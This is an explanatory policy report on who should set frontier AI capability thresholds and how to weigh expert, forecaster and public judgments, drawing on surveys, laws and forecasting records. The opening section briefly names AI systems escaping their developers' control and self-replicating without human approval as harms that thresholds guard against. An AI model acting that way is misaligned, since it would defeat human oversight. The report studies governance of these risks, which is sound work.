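# Whose judgments should set AI capability thresholds, and how to weight them

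## What AI capability thresholds are and who sets them

An AI capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will add safeguards, pause development, or refuse to release the system. Developers and governments set thresholds early so that they decide how to respond before anyone has a finished product to defend. The thresholds discussed here apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and address large-scale harms such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control.

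Testers can measure much of what a model can do, but they cannot tell from a test score how likely somebody is to use that ability to cause a disaster, much less how large a chance of disaster people should accept. Somebody has to judge both, and people in different positions judge them differently.

### Four kinds of threshold

Policy documents use the word "threshold" for at least four things.

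A **capability threshold** names an ability. OpenAI's framework, as of late 2025, had one for AI that speeds up AI research. The company would cross it by achieving a generational improvement in its models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) singles out this threshold because it contains numbers. Most companies' thresholds have none, and a typical one uses the phrase "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do when given an AI system.

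A **risk threshold** limits the harm itself by setting a maximum probability for damage of at least a given severity over a given period. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a 2025 workshop. Among AI companies, xAI's framework gave a severity (more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but no probability, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed combined the two.

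**Red lines** are capabilities that nobody should build or release, whatever the safeguards. By contrast, a developer that reaches a capability threshold can usually continue once it adds protections. The best-known list of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Western and Chinese scientists agreed on a non-binding statement in Beijing in March 2024. One of its five red lines rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without a person's explicit approval and help.

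Finally, a **training-compute threshold** counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, so lawmakers mostly use it to decide which companies must do the harder work of assessing danger. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as more models cross it. The chairs who drafted the EU's guidance on these models assumed it would cover some 5 to 15 companies, but warned when it was published that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years.

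These labels vary between documents. Some writers count the required safeguards as part of the capability threshold, and OpenAI has used "risk thresholds" for what others call capability thresholds. The clearest usage is to call the ability the threshold and the safeguards the response to it.

### Whose judgments are at issue

Several governments have set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI and advise on its risks. One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, has hired technical staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it has no regulation to enforce, as the same EU chairs pointed out. An institute in that position can influence a threshold through the quality of its advice and the standing of the people it consults, whom it can draw from four groups.

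*Developers* know their own models best and see test results that outsiders don't. They also earn money from releasing the models. *Domain specialists* are experts in the field where the harm would occur, such as virology or computer security, and can judge whether a model helps with the step that was holding attackers back. *Forecasters* regularly put probabilities on future events and have their answers scored. Those with the best records in forecasting tournaments, mostly generalists, are called superforecasters. *Affected communities* are the people who would be harmed if the threshold were wrong, such as patients at a hospital whose computers an attacker could shut down.

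The groups overlap, since a virologist may work for an AI company and everyone is a member of the public. When setting thresholds, they differ in what each can be expected to know and what each stands to gain or lose.

### Who sets thresholds in late 2026

AI capability thresholds are mostly set by the developers themselves. Governments have written a good deal about thresholds since 2024, but they have nearly always told companies to adopt, publish and follow them, leaving each company to choose the level.

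The pattern dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the UK and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen initial signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. More companies joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

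The wording on outside input is weak. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) calls for "input from trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". It does not define trusted actors, so each company can choose its own. A later paragraph asks companies to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the adequacy of the company's framework. A company could satisfy that paragraph by stating that it consulted none of them.

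In Seoul, governments also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, and to draw up proposals with companies, civil society and academia before the next summit, in France (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). At that summit, the UK institute and the AI unit of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, held the workshop mentioned above, with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office. Participants wanted governments, developers, civil society, academia and the public to be involved in setting thresholds. The workshop account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports no agreed figures, and one of its open questions is how AI experts and experts from other fields could work together on thresholds.

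#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU has gone furthest in prescribing the form of a threshold. Companies can voluntarily use its Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, normally requires a company to define "risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies, in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also add a safety margin, justify the whole scheme, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

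CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk to accept under the Code. They must decide beforehand, so that they cannot loosen the standard just before a release. The Code also lets them choose whom to consult, listing expert panels and community consultations among the methods they may use to gather information. Companies must estimate when they will exceed their current highest tier, and may use aggregate forecasts and surveys to do so. A company's framework must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders influence the decision to go ahead.

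#### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers, with almost identical wording that treats capability thresholds as the developer's own. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers (those with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations) to publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches defining and assessing "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to determine whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

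The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. This definition sets how severe the harm must be, but it does not quantify "material" or specify what level of ability creates such a risk. Once a company has chosen a threshold, it has some legal force, because a company that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. California will also review its definitions every year, with input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, but the review concerns which models and companies the law covers, not where those companies set their thresholds.

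New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's phrase about thresholds but is slightly stricter, requiring the company to describe "in detail" how it handles them. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

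Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the only one of the three laws to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the version that the state senate passed, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor both start in January 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the auditor reports only on whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, so a company could pass even if virologists thought its threshold was too high.

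*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the general approach. It argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, so the law lets companies design their own risk practices and has government verify their claims. This is a reasonable case for letting developers write the technical parts of a framework, but a weaker one for letting them choose how much risk everyone else will bear, because government can verify whether a company kept to its threshold without establishing whether the threshold was a good one.

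A federal law could move that choice to government. Federal policymakers are working through similar questions, and Ziosi suggests that they could use California's experience as evidence.

#### What companies do with the freedom

Developers' published frameworks show little sign that they use their discretion to consult widely. If they did, it would matter less who formally decides. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input about that tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and information shared through industry forums.

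OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors did. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous one without equal protections. Such clauses give the least careful developer some influence over other developers' thresholds.

These scores measure what companies put in writing, so they may miss people a company consulted but did not mention. The criteria come from SaferAI's own earlier work, and several frameworks have changed since. Still, a private process does little to help outsiders learn whose judgment a threshold reflects.

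### What experts think the arrangement should be

The most direct evidence on who should set thresholds is a survey by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, of whom 166 (44%) responded. About 70% of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI policy experts and the rest to AI researchers outside it. Respondents rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and around 125 people answered the ones about who should be involved.

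| Question | Option | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| | Governments alone | -0.42 |
| | AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| | AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| Who should give input? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
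| | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| | AI companies (if they do not set the thresholds) | 1.12 |
| | People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |

Of the 98 statements the experts rated, the one that had companies alone setting thresholds scored lowest, and the one about conflicts of interest scored second highest, at 1.54. The experts were almost exactly neutral about a middle option, in which governments set outer bounds and give high-level guidance while companies set individual thresholds. The EU has since adopted roughly this arrangement.

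The panels that survey respondents preferred would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected parties. The idea is popular partly because respondents who wanted scientists in charge and those who wanted communities in charge could both agree with it. Some respondents were concerned that the public and the people most at risk often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. The 45 participants in an open online consultation alongside the survey split along similar lines, with twelve stressing expert assessment and eight stressing public consultation.

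Respondents agreed less about what a panel should use to justify a risk threshold. They gave lukewarm and nearly equal support to surveys of expert opinion (0.63), thresholds borrowed from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (-0.02) on inferring acceptable risk from what people tolerate in daily life, such as driving. They agreed much more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56, the top score in the survey), and they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) as verifiers.

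Schuett and colleagues report five gaps between private-sector respondents and everyone else, none of which concerns who should set thresholds. Private-sector respondents leaned against using training compute to select models for closer scrutiny (-0.17 versus 0.79) and against separate thresholds for open models, whose trained parameters are widely available (-0.42 versus 0.52). They were less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 versus 1.33) and less concerned about the limits of current tests (0.67 versus 1.45). They were neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, while others mildly agreed (-0.08 versus 0.70). The private-sector group was small, probably about 25 people, and was not limited to developers. The respondents who agreed to be named include staff of Google and Microsoft, but also of consultancies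 and firms that sell AI assurance. The gaps therefore suggest how developers might differ from others on a panel, but they don't measure that difference.

The survey has other weaknesses. It included no question about whether thresholds are a good tool, and respondents may have understood terms like "enforceable" differently. They answered in autumn 2024, before the EU published its Code or any of the three states enacted its law. Most important for this report, the sample consists of people who work on AI and AI policy, so their mild support for consulting affected people does not show what affected people think. The answer options left out forecasters and covered domain specialists only insofar as they work at research institutions.

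The survey also covered only whom to consult, not how much weight to give each person's judgment. Academics scored 1.43 and the public 0.66, which shows how strongly respondents wanted each group consulted but is no reason to count an academic's estimate twice as heavily as anyone else's. If a panel's virologists put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and its forecasters put it at one in fifty thousand, these results would not help the panel decide which number to use.

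## Which parts of a threshold are facts and which are value judgments

The virologists and forecasters on that panel disagree about a fact, even though nobody can look it up. Two forecasters who agree that the risk is one in fifty thousand can still disagree about whether that is too high, which is a value judgment. A record of accuracy is a reason to trust someone's estimate, but not to let that person decide how much danger everyone else should live with. A safety institute therefore has to separate the factual questions from the value judgments before it chooses whose judgment to use on each.

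Setting a capability threshold involves at least five questions. In the table, a false alarm means treating a model as dangerous when it is not, and a miss means treating a dangerous model as safe.

| Question | What could prove an answer wrong |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Test results, or users who later get more out of it |
| How much does that ability raise the chance of harm? | Trials of single steps towards the harm; actual incidents, which are rare |
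| How far do safeguards reduce that chance? | Attempts to break the safeguards; misuse that gets past them |
| How much risk is tolerable? | Nothing |
| How much worse is a miss than a false alarm? | Nothing, once people agree on the consequences of each |

An institute can score people for accuracy only on the top three rows, and even there the chance of harm is hard to score. If the virologists are right, 99.9% of years pass without a disaster, and if the forecasters are right, 99.998% do, so a year without one is almost no evidence of who is closer. A disaster would be fifty times as likely on the virologists' estimate, but by then the threshold would have failed. An institute can instead score predictions about intermediate steps towards the harm, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task with a model's help.

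The bottom two rows depend partly on facts. How many people a miss would kill is a factual question, and so is how long patients would wait for a drug if a false alarm held up a useful model. Surveys can measure how much risk people say they would accept. But no observation could show that a particular way of weighing the deaths against the delay is mistaken.

### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

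In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper with the same title as the workshop account, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose that a company first set a risk threshold, the most risk it will accept. This could be a limit on how many percentage points its system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The company would then build a risk model, which maps how the system's abilities could lead to that harm, and use it to look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk passes the limit, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, which the company mostly acts on from then on.

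The proposal responds to weaknesses in each kind of threshold. A model's capabilities are an imperfect measure of risk, because harm also depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. A company that sets capability thresholds directly still accepts some level of risk without stating it, and may unknowingly accept far more from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Risk thresholds can use the same unit for both, such as expected deaths. They also commit the company before it has test results that it could explain away.

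Risk estimates are too unreliable to act on directly, and this is also the proposal's main weakness. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A capability threshold derived from a poor risk estimate will be wrong too, and it may look more solid than the estimate did. Koessler and colleagues respond that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them. For example, a company could leave a capability threshold unchanged if it had good reason to doubt an estimate that implied a stricter one. That is sensible, but it also lets the company make some of the self-serving arguments that a risk threshold was meant to prevent.

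They also expect companies to produce low estimates when a high one would be expensive. One remedy they suggest is to ask different assessors about different steps, so that no single assessor controls the total. For a biological attack, these steps might run from the first idea to release. Two years later, such estimates were still scarce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its thresholds for misuse on expected harm, but for biological risk it lists experts' estimates of uplift at each stage as a key missing input. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds.

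Even with perfect estimates, somebody would have to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so, and their examples from other industries show how far regulators can differ. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a probability of one in a million per year. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels allows only one in a hundred billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Part of the gap may come from what each limit covers, but the rest presumably reflects different judgments about acceptable risk more than disagreement about how accidents happen.

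### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

Suppose that a panel puts the probability that a model has a dangerous capability at p, and the developer must either add safeguards or carry on without them. Adding safeguards wastes money and time if the capability is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice when

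p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

The cut-off probability for acting depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If it is 9 times as bad, the cut-off is 10%. Two panels that use these ratios and agree on a probability of 5% will therefore reach opposite decisions. If one false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the first panel expects 4.95 units from carrying on and 0.95 from acting, so it acts. The second expects 0.45 units from carrying on and 0.95 from acting, so it does not.

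These panels already agree on the forecast, so better forecasting would not resolve their disagreement. At 5%, the break-even ratio is 19 to 1, so they only need to settle whether a miss is more or less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

The ratio depends on facts as well as values, because C_miss is an average over everything that might follow a miss, including the case where nobody ever exploits the capability. One panel could arrive at 99 and the other at 9 because the first thinks a successful attack is eleven times as likely, which is a factual disagreement, or because it gives deaths more weight relative to delay, which is a value judgment. An institute that asks only for the ratio cannot tell which explanation is right. It should ask how likely and how large the damage would be, and separately how much that damage matters.

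The formula also assumes that people should choose whatever has the best expected result. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) illustrates this rule with Socrates' case for inquiry, which holds that if knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of seeking it, seeking it is rational even with a 0.001 chance of success. Jeffrey contrasted the rule with minimax, from the statistician Abraham Wald, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A panel using minimax would add safeguards whenever a miss was worse than a false alarm, however low a probability the experts gave the capability. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general rule, but he conceded that it suits some situations and that nobody had a good account of which ones.

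How cautious to be when the probabilities are uncertain is thus another value judgment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and to err on the side of safety when data are scarce. This implies that a miss is worse than a false alarm, but not how much worse, so cut-offs of 1% and 10% would both be consistent with the advice.

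### Whether experts can keep values out of their estimates

Experts could supply the probability in the formula and somebody else the costs, but philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can estimate the probability without making value judgments of their own.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

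Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict of "safe" can suit both. The scientist should give both the same probability that the batch is free of live virus, and each can decide according to what is at stake.

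Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, and so must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and did not resemble ordinary science, where textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

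The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that value judgments enter even before scientists have a probability to report. By then they have chosen a method, classified their data and interpreted the results, and they could be wrong at each step. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in laboratory animals. Over 14 years, three groups examined the same slides of rat liver and got different results because they had different standards for what counts as a cancerous lesion. A stricter standard is more likely to miss real cancers but less likely to blame dioxin for harmless changes.

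Choosing a level of statistical significance involves the same trade-off. For a given experiment, a stricter level reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both. Somebody has already made these choices by the time a regulator sees the result, usually by following the custom of the field. In Douglas's account, values affect only which errors a scientist should take more care to avoid. They don't count as evidence, so wanting a chemical to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

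Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, extends the argument to people who advise governments, because they have to put their findings into a form they can communicate. An adviser who must call a risk either "low" or "medium", and is unsure which is right, has to consider which mistake would be worse.

### What counts as "meaningful uplift"

The phrase "meaningful uplift," which developers' thresholds leave undefined, is a good test of both sides of this argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses similar wording for a level at which access would "significantly enhance" an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools.

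Imagine a trial in which 200 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and 200 attempt it without. Twenty succeed with the model and ten without it. A virologist who reported that the model gives meaningful uplift would be combining a measurement with an opinion about how much extra danger matters, and no later event could show that the report was wrong. The virologist would do much better to follow Jeffrey's advice and report that the success rate rose from 5% to 10%, and that the true increase probably lies between zero and about 10 percentage points, leaving others to decide whether that is too much. An institute could also ask specialists to predict the increase before the trial and score their predictions afterwards.

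Douglas's point also applies to this trial. By a standard statistical test, the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Summarizing it as "no significant uplift" therefore relies on a convention under which false negatives are more acceptable than false positives, an odd preference when a false negative is a missed weapons risk. Reporting the range avoids this problem, but the trial's designers still had to decide who counts as a novice and how good a result counts as success. A lenient standard will count some people who could never have carried out an attack.

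They also had to decide what the novices without the model could use. Koessler and colleagues note that the right baseline is unclear. It could be a world with no AI, one with competitors' current systems, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models. If each company measures its new model against everything already available, each increase may look small while the total grows. Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. In the trial, "doubled the success rate" and "helped one novice in twenty" describe the same result, but the first sounds much more alarming.

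Jeffrey's division of labour therefore still works for the final judgment, as long as the people responsible for the values also have a say before the trial begins. They should choose the baseline and the standard of success, or at least see the results under each reasonable choice. A public panel can't make every small decision in an experiment, so specialists will still make some value judgments. An institute can ask them to write down the judgments most likely to change the answer.

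### Giving each question to a different group

*Public participation in decision making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) describes a three-step procedure that assigns different questions to different people. Peter Dienel developed the procedure in West Germany in the 1970s, and Ortwin Renn later modified it.

1. Organised groups with a stake in the decision say what matters to them. Analysts arrange each group's concerns into a "value tree", with general values at the top and measurable criteria below, and merge the trees into one. A group can give zero weight to a criterion it dislikes, but it cannot remove it.
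2. Experts estimate how each option would perform on each criterion. They work in groups of three or four, and the groups furthest from the median defend their answers before everyone. The experts then change groups and try again until the answers stop moving. The ranges in the last round become the estimates, together with the reasons for any remaining disagreement.
3. Randomly selected citizens, about 25 to a panel, spend three to five days hearing from experts and interest groups. They then weigh the criteria against each other and recommend an option.

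Renn and colleagues keep interest groups away from both the estimates and the weights, because they expect these groups to adjust either one until their favourite option wins. Under the same rule, AI developers could say what a false alarm would cost them and give evidence to the citizens, but they could not decide how much weight that cost gets.

The most prominent trial was a three-year study of energy policy that the West German research ministry started in 1982. Thirteen interest groups produced 141 criteria, about 30 experts assessed four energy scenarios, and 24 citizen panels in seven communities judged them. All 24 panels rejected the scenario with high energy supply and preferred conservation. They considered nuclear power undesirable but necessary for some time, so they evidently did not just choose whatever sounded safest.

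The study's scientific advisers valued the first two steps and criticised the third. Some doubted that untrained people could follow complex data, and others objected that a citizen panel is accountable to nobody after it disbands. The reviewers agreed that such panels were competent on local matters, such as where to build a road, but disagreed about whether their views should carry weight nationally. This disagreement is a serious difficulty for AI thresholds, which are not local matters. Also, only 20% of the people invited took part, and almost none of the participants were self-employed.

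A smaller trial in New Jersey, about spreading sewage sludge on a university's research farm, shows why it helps to ask people what they care about. Local residents worried most that their farming community would become known as a waste dump and that pollutants would build up in the soil. The experts had expected them to worry about smell, traffic and polluted groundwater. The residents also distrusted the ready-made procedure, kept meeting without the organisers, and rejected the project, which the university then withdrew.

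A 1983 report from the US National Research Council popularised the distinction between assessing risks and managing them. The council's *Understanding Risk* (1996), written by a 17-member committee, objected to keeping the two steps apart. In the opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the committee agreed that specialists should not make society's value choices. It pointed out that no analysis can determine whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for two. But it wanted analysis (expert methods for answering factual questions) and deliberation (discussion among everyone concerned) to inform each other from the start. Otherwise experts may carefully answer a question that nobody needed answered. The US Environmental Protection Agency had spent $6 million reassessing the dangers of dioxin, largely to settle how it relates to cancer.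 People living near a proposed incinerator, for whom dioxin was one chemical among many, might care more about whether their area already had its share of toxic sites.

California tried the sequential approach and had to abandon it, according to *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, a later chapter. The state's environmental agency set out to rank environmental risks and gave the technical and social questions to separate committees, which were to meet with each other only near the end. Participants objected that the technical committees might overlook how unequally the risks fell on different communities. The agency redesigned the process so that the committees could influence each other, and the analysts then paid more attention to inequality. The governor later distanced himself from the findings, so the redesign did not win political support. The chapter mentions Renn's procedure as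 a source of ideas, but says that too few people had used it to justify a confident recommendation.

The two approaches are easier to combine than they look. Renn's procedure already puts people's concerns before the estimates, and the committee mainly adds that each group should be able to go back and change the questions. Time is the bigger obstacle, since AI companies release several generations of models in the three years the German study took. An institute could save time by asking citizens once how to weigh misses against false alarms and reusing their answer for several models, while specialists and forecasters update the probabilities for each new one. It would have to consult the citizens again if the specialists found a kind of harm the panels had never discussed.

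## What domain specialists and forecasters have got right and wrong about AI

Updating the probabilities for each new model helps only if specialists and forecasters are good at estimating them. Since 2022, researchers have asked both groups the same questions about AI and compared their forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups have usually underestimated AI's test scores. In the one large laboratory trial they forecast, both greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do. The more accurate group has varied by question.

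### Forecasting test scores

The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, gathered 169 superforecasters and domain specialists to answer questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025, and the organisers published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

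Four of those questions tracked AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
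| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists clearly did better, though even they gave the actual outcome only a one-in-four chance. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and this affected all four results, so the four are not really separate tests.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, well within chance. The specialists lost their lead partly on climate technology, where they overestimated progress more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01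 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

A sample of the educated public did far worse than either group. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. This is a good reason not to ask the public for probabilities, as opposed to value judgments.

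Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. But the medians did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that they beat one that assumed no change. The questions favoured these algorithms, since many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, an institute can extend a trend almost for free. By July 2026, AI models had probably matched superforecasters on a general forecasting benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so an institute could also use them. A human panel is most worth paying for where a trend might break or where nobody has the data to identify one.

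#### Newer forecasts, 2025 to 2026

The same organisation has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts are mostly specialists in AI and its effects, including scientists, economists and people in industry and policy. These experts have repeatedly underestimated how well AI systems would score on tests.

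In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. The jump was a little less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out below the post, the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

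In spring 2026, the panel forecast a different measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The best model's result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

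In the most recent check, Todd (2026), a member of the panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. His forecasts were bolder than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, found by its AI agents.

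Todd chose which forecasts to look back on, so this is weaker evidence than a scored tournament. The article also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Experts can evidently underestimate AI's performance on tests without overlooking or underestimating all of its effects.

People don't always underestimate test scores. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people recruited by the AI Digest newsletter, many of them junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills and about 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. They did well on these questions, but because they had volunteered, they are probably more representative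 of enthusiasts than of AI professionals.

### Forecasting what a test score means for risk

A high test score matters for a capability threshold mainly because it may mean the model is dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about this link directly in a 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

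The specialists' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI, tested in early 2026, had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with virology experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to reach that level. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The specialists were badly wrong on a question in their own field, and the forecasters did no better.

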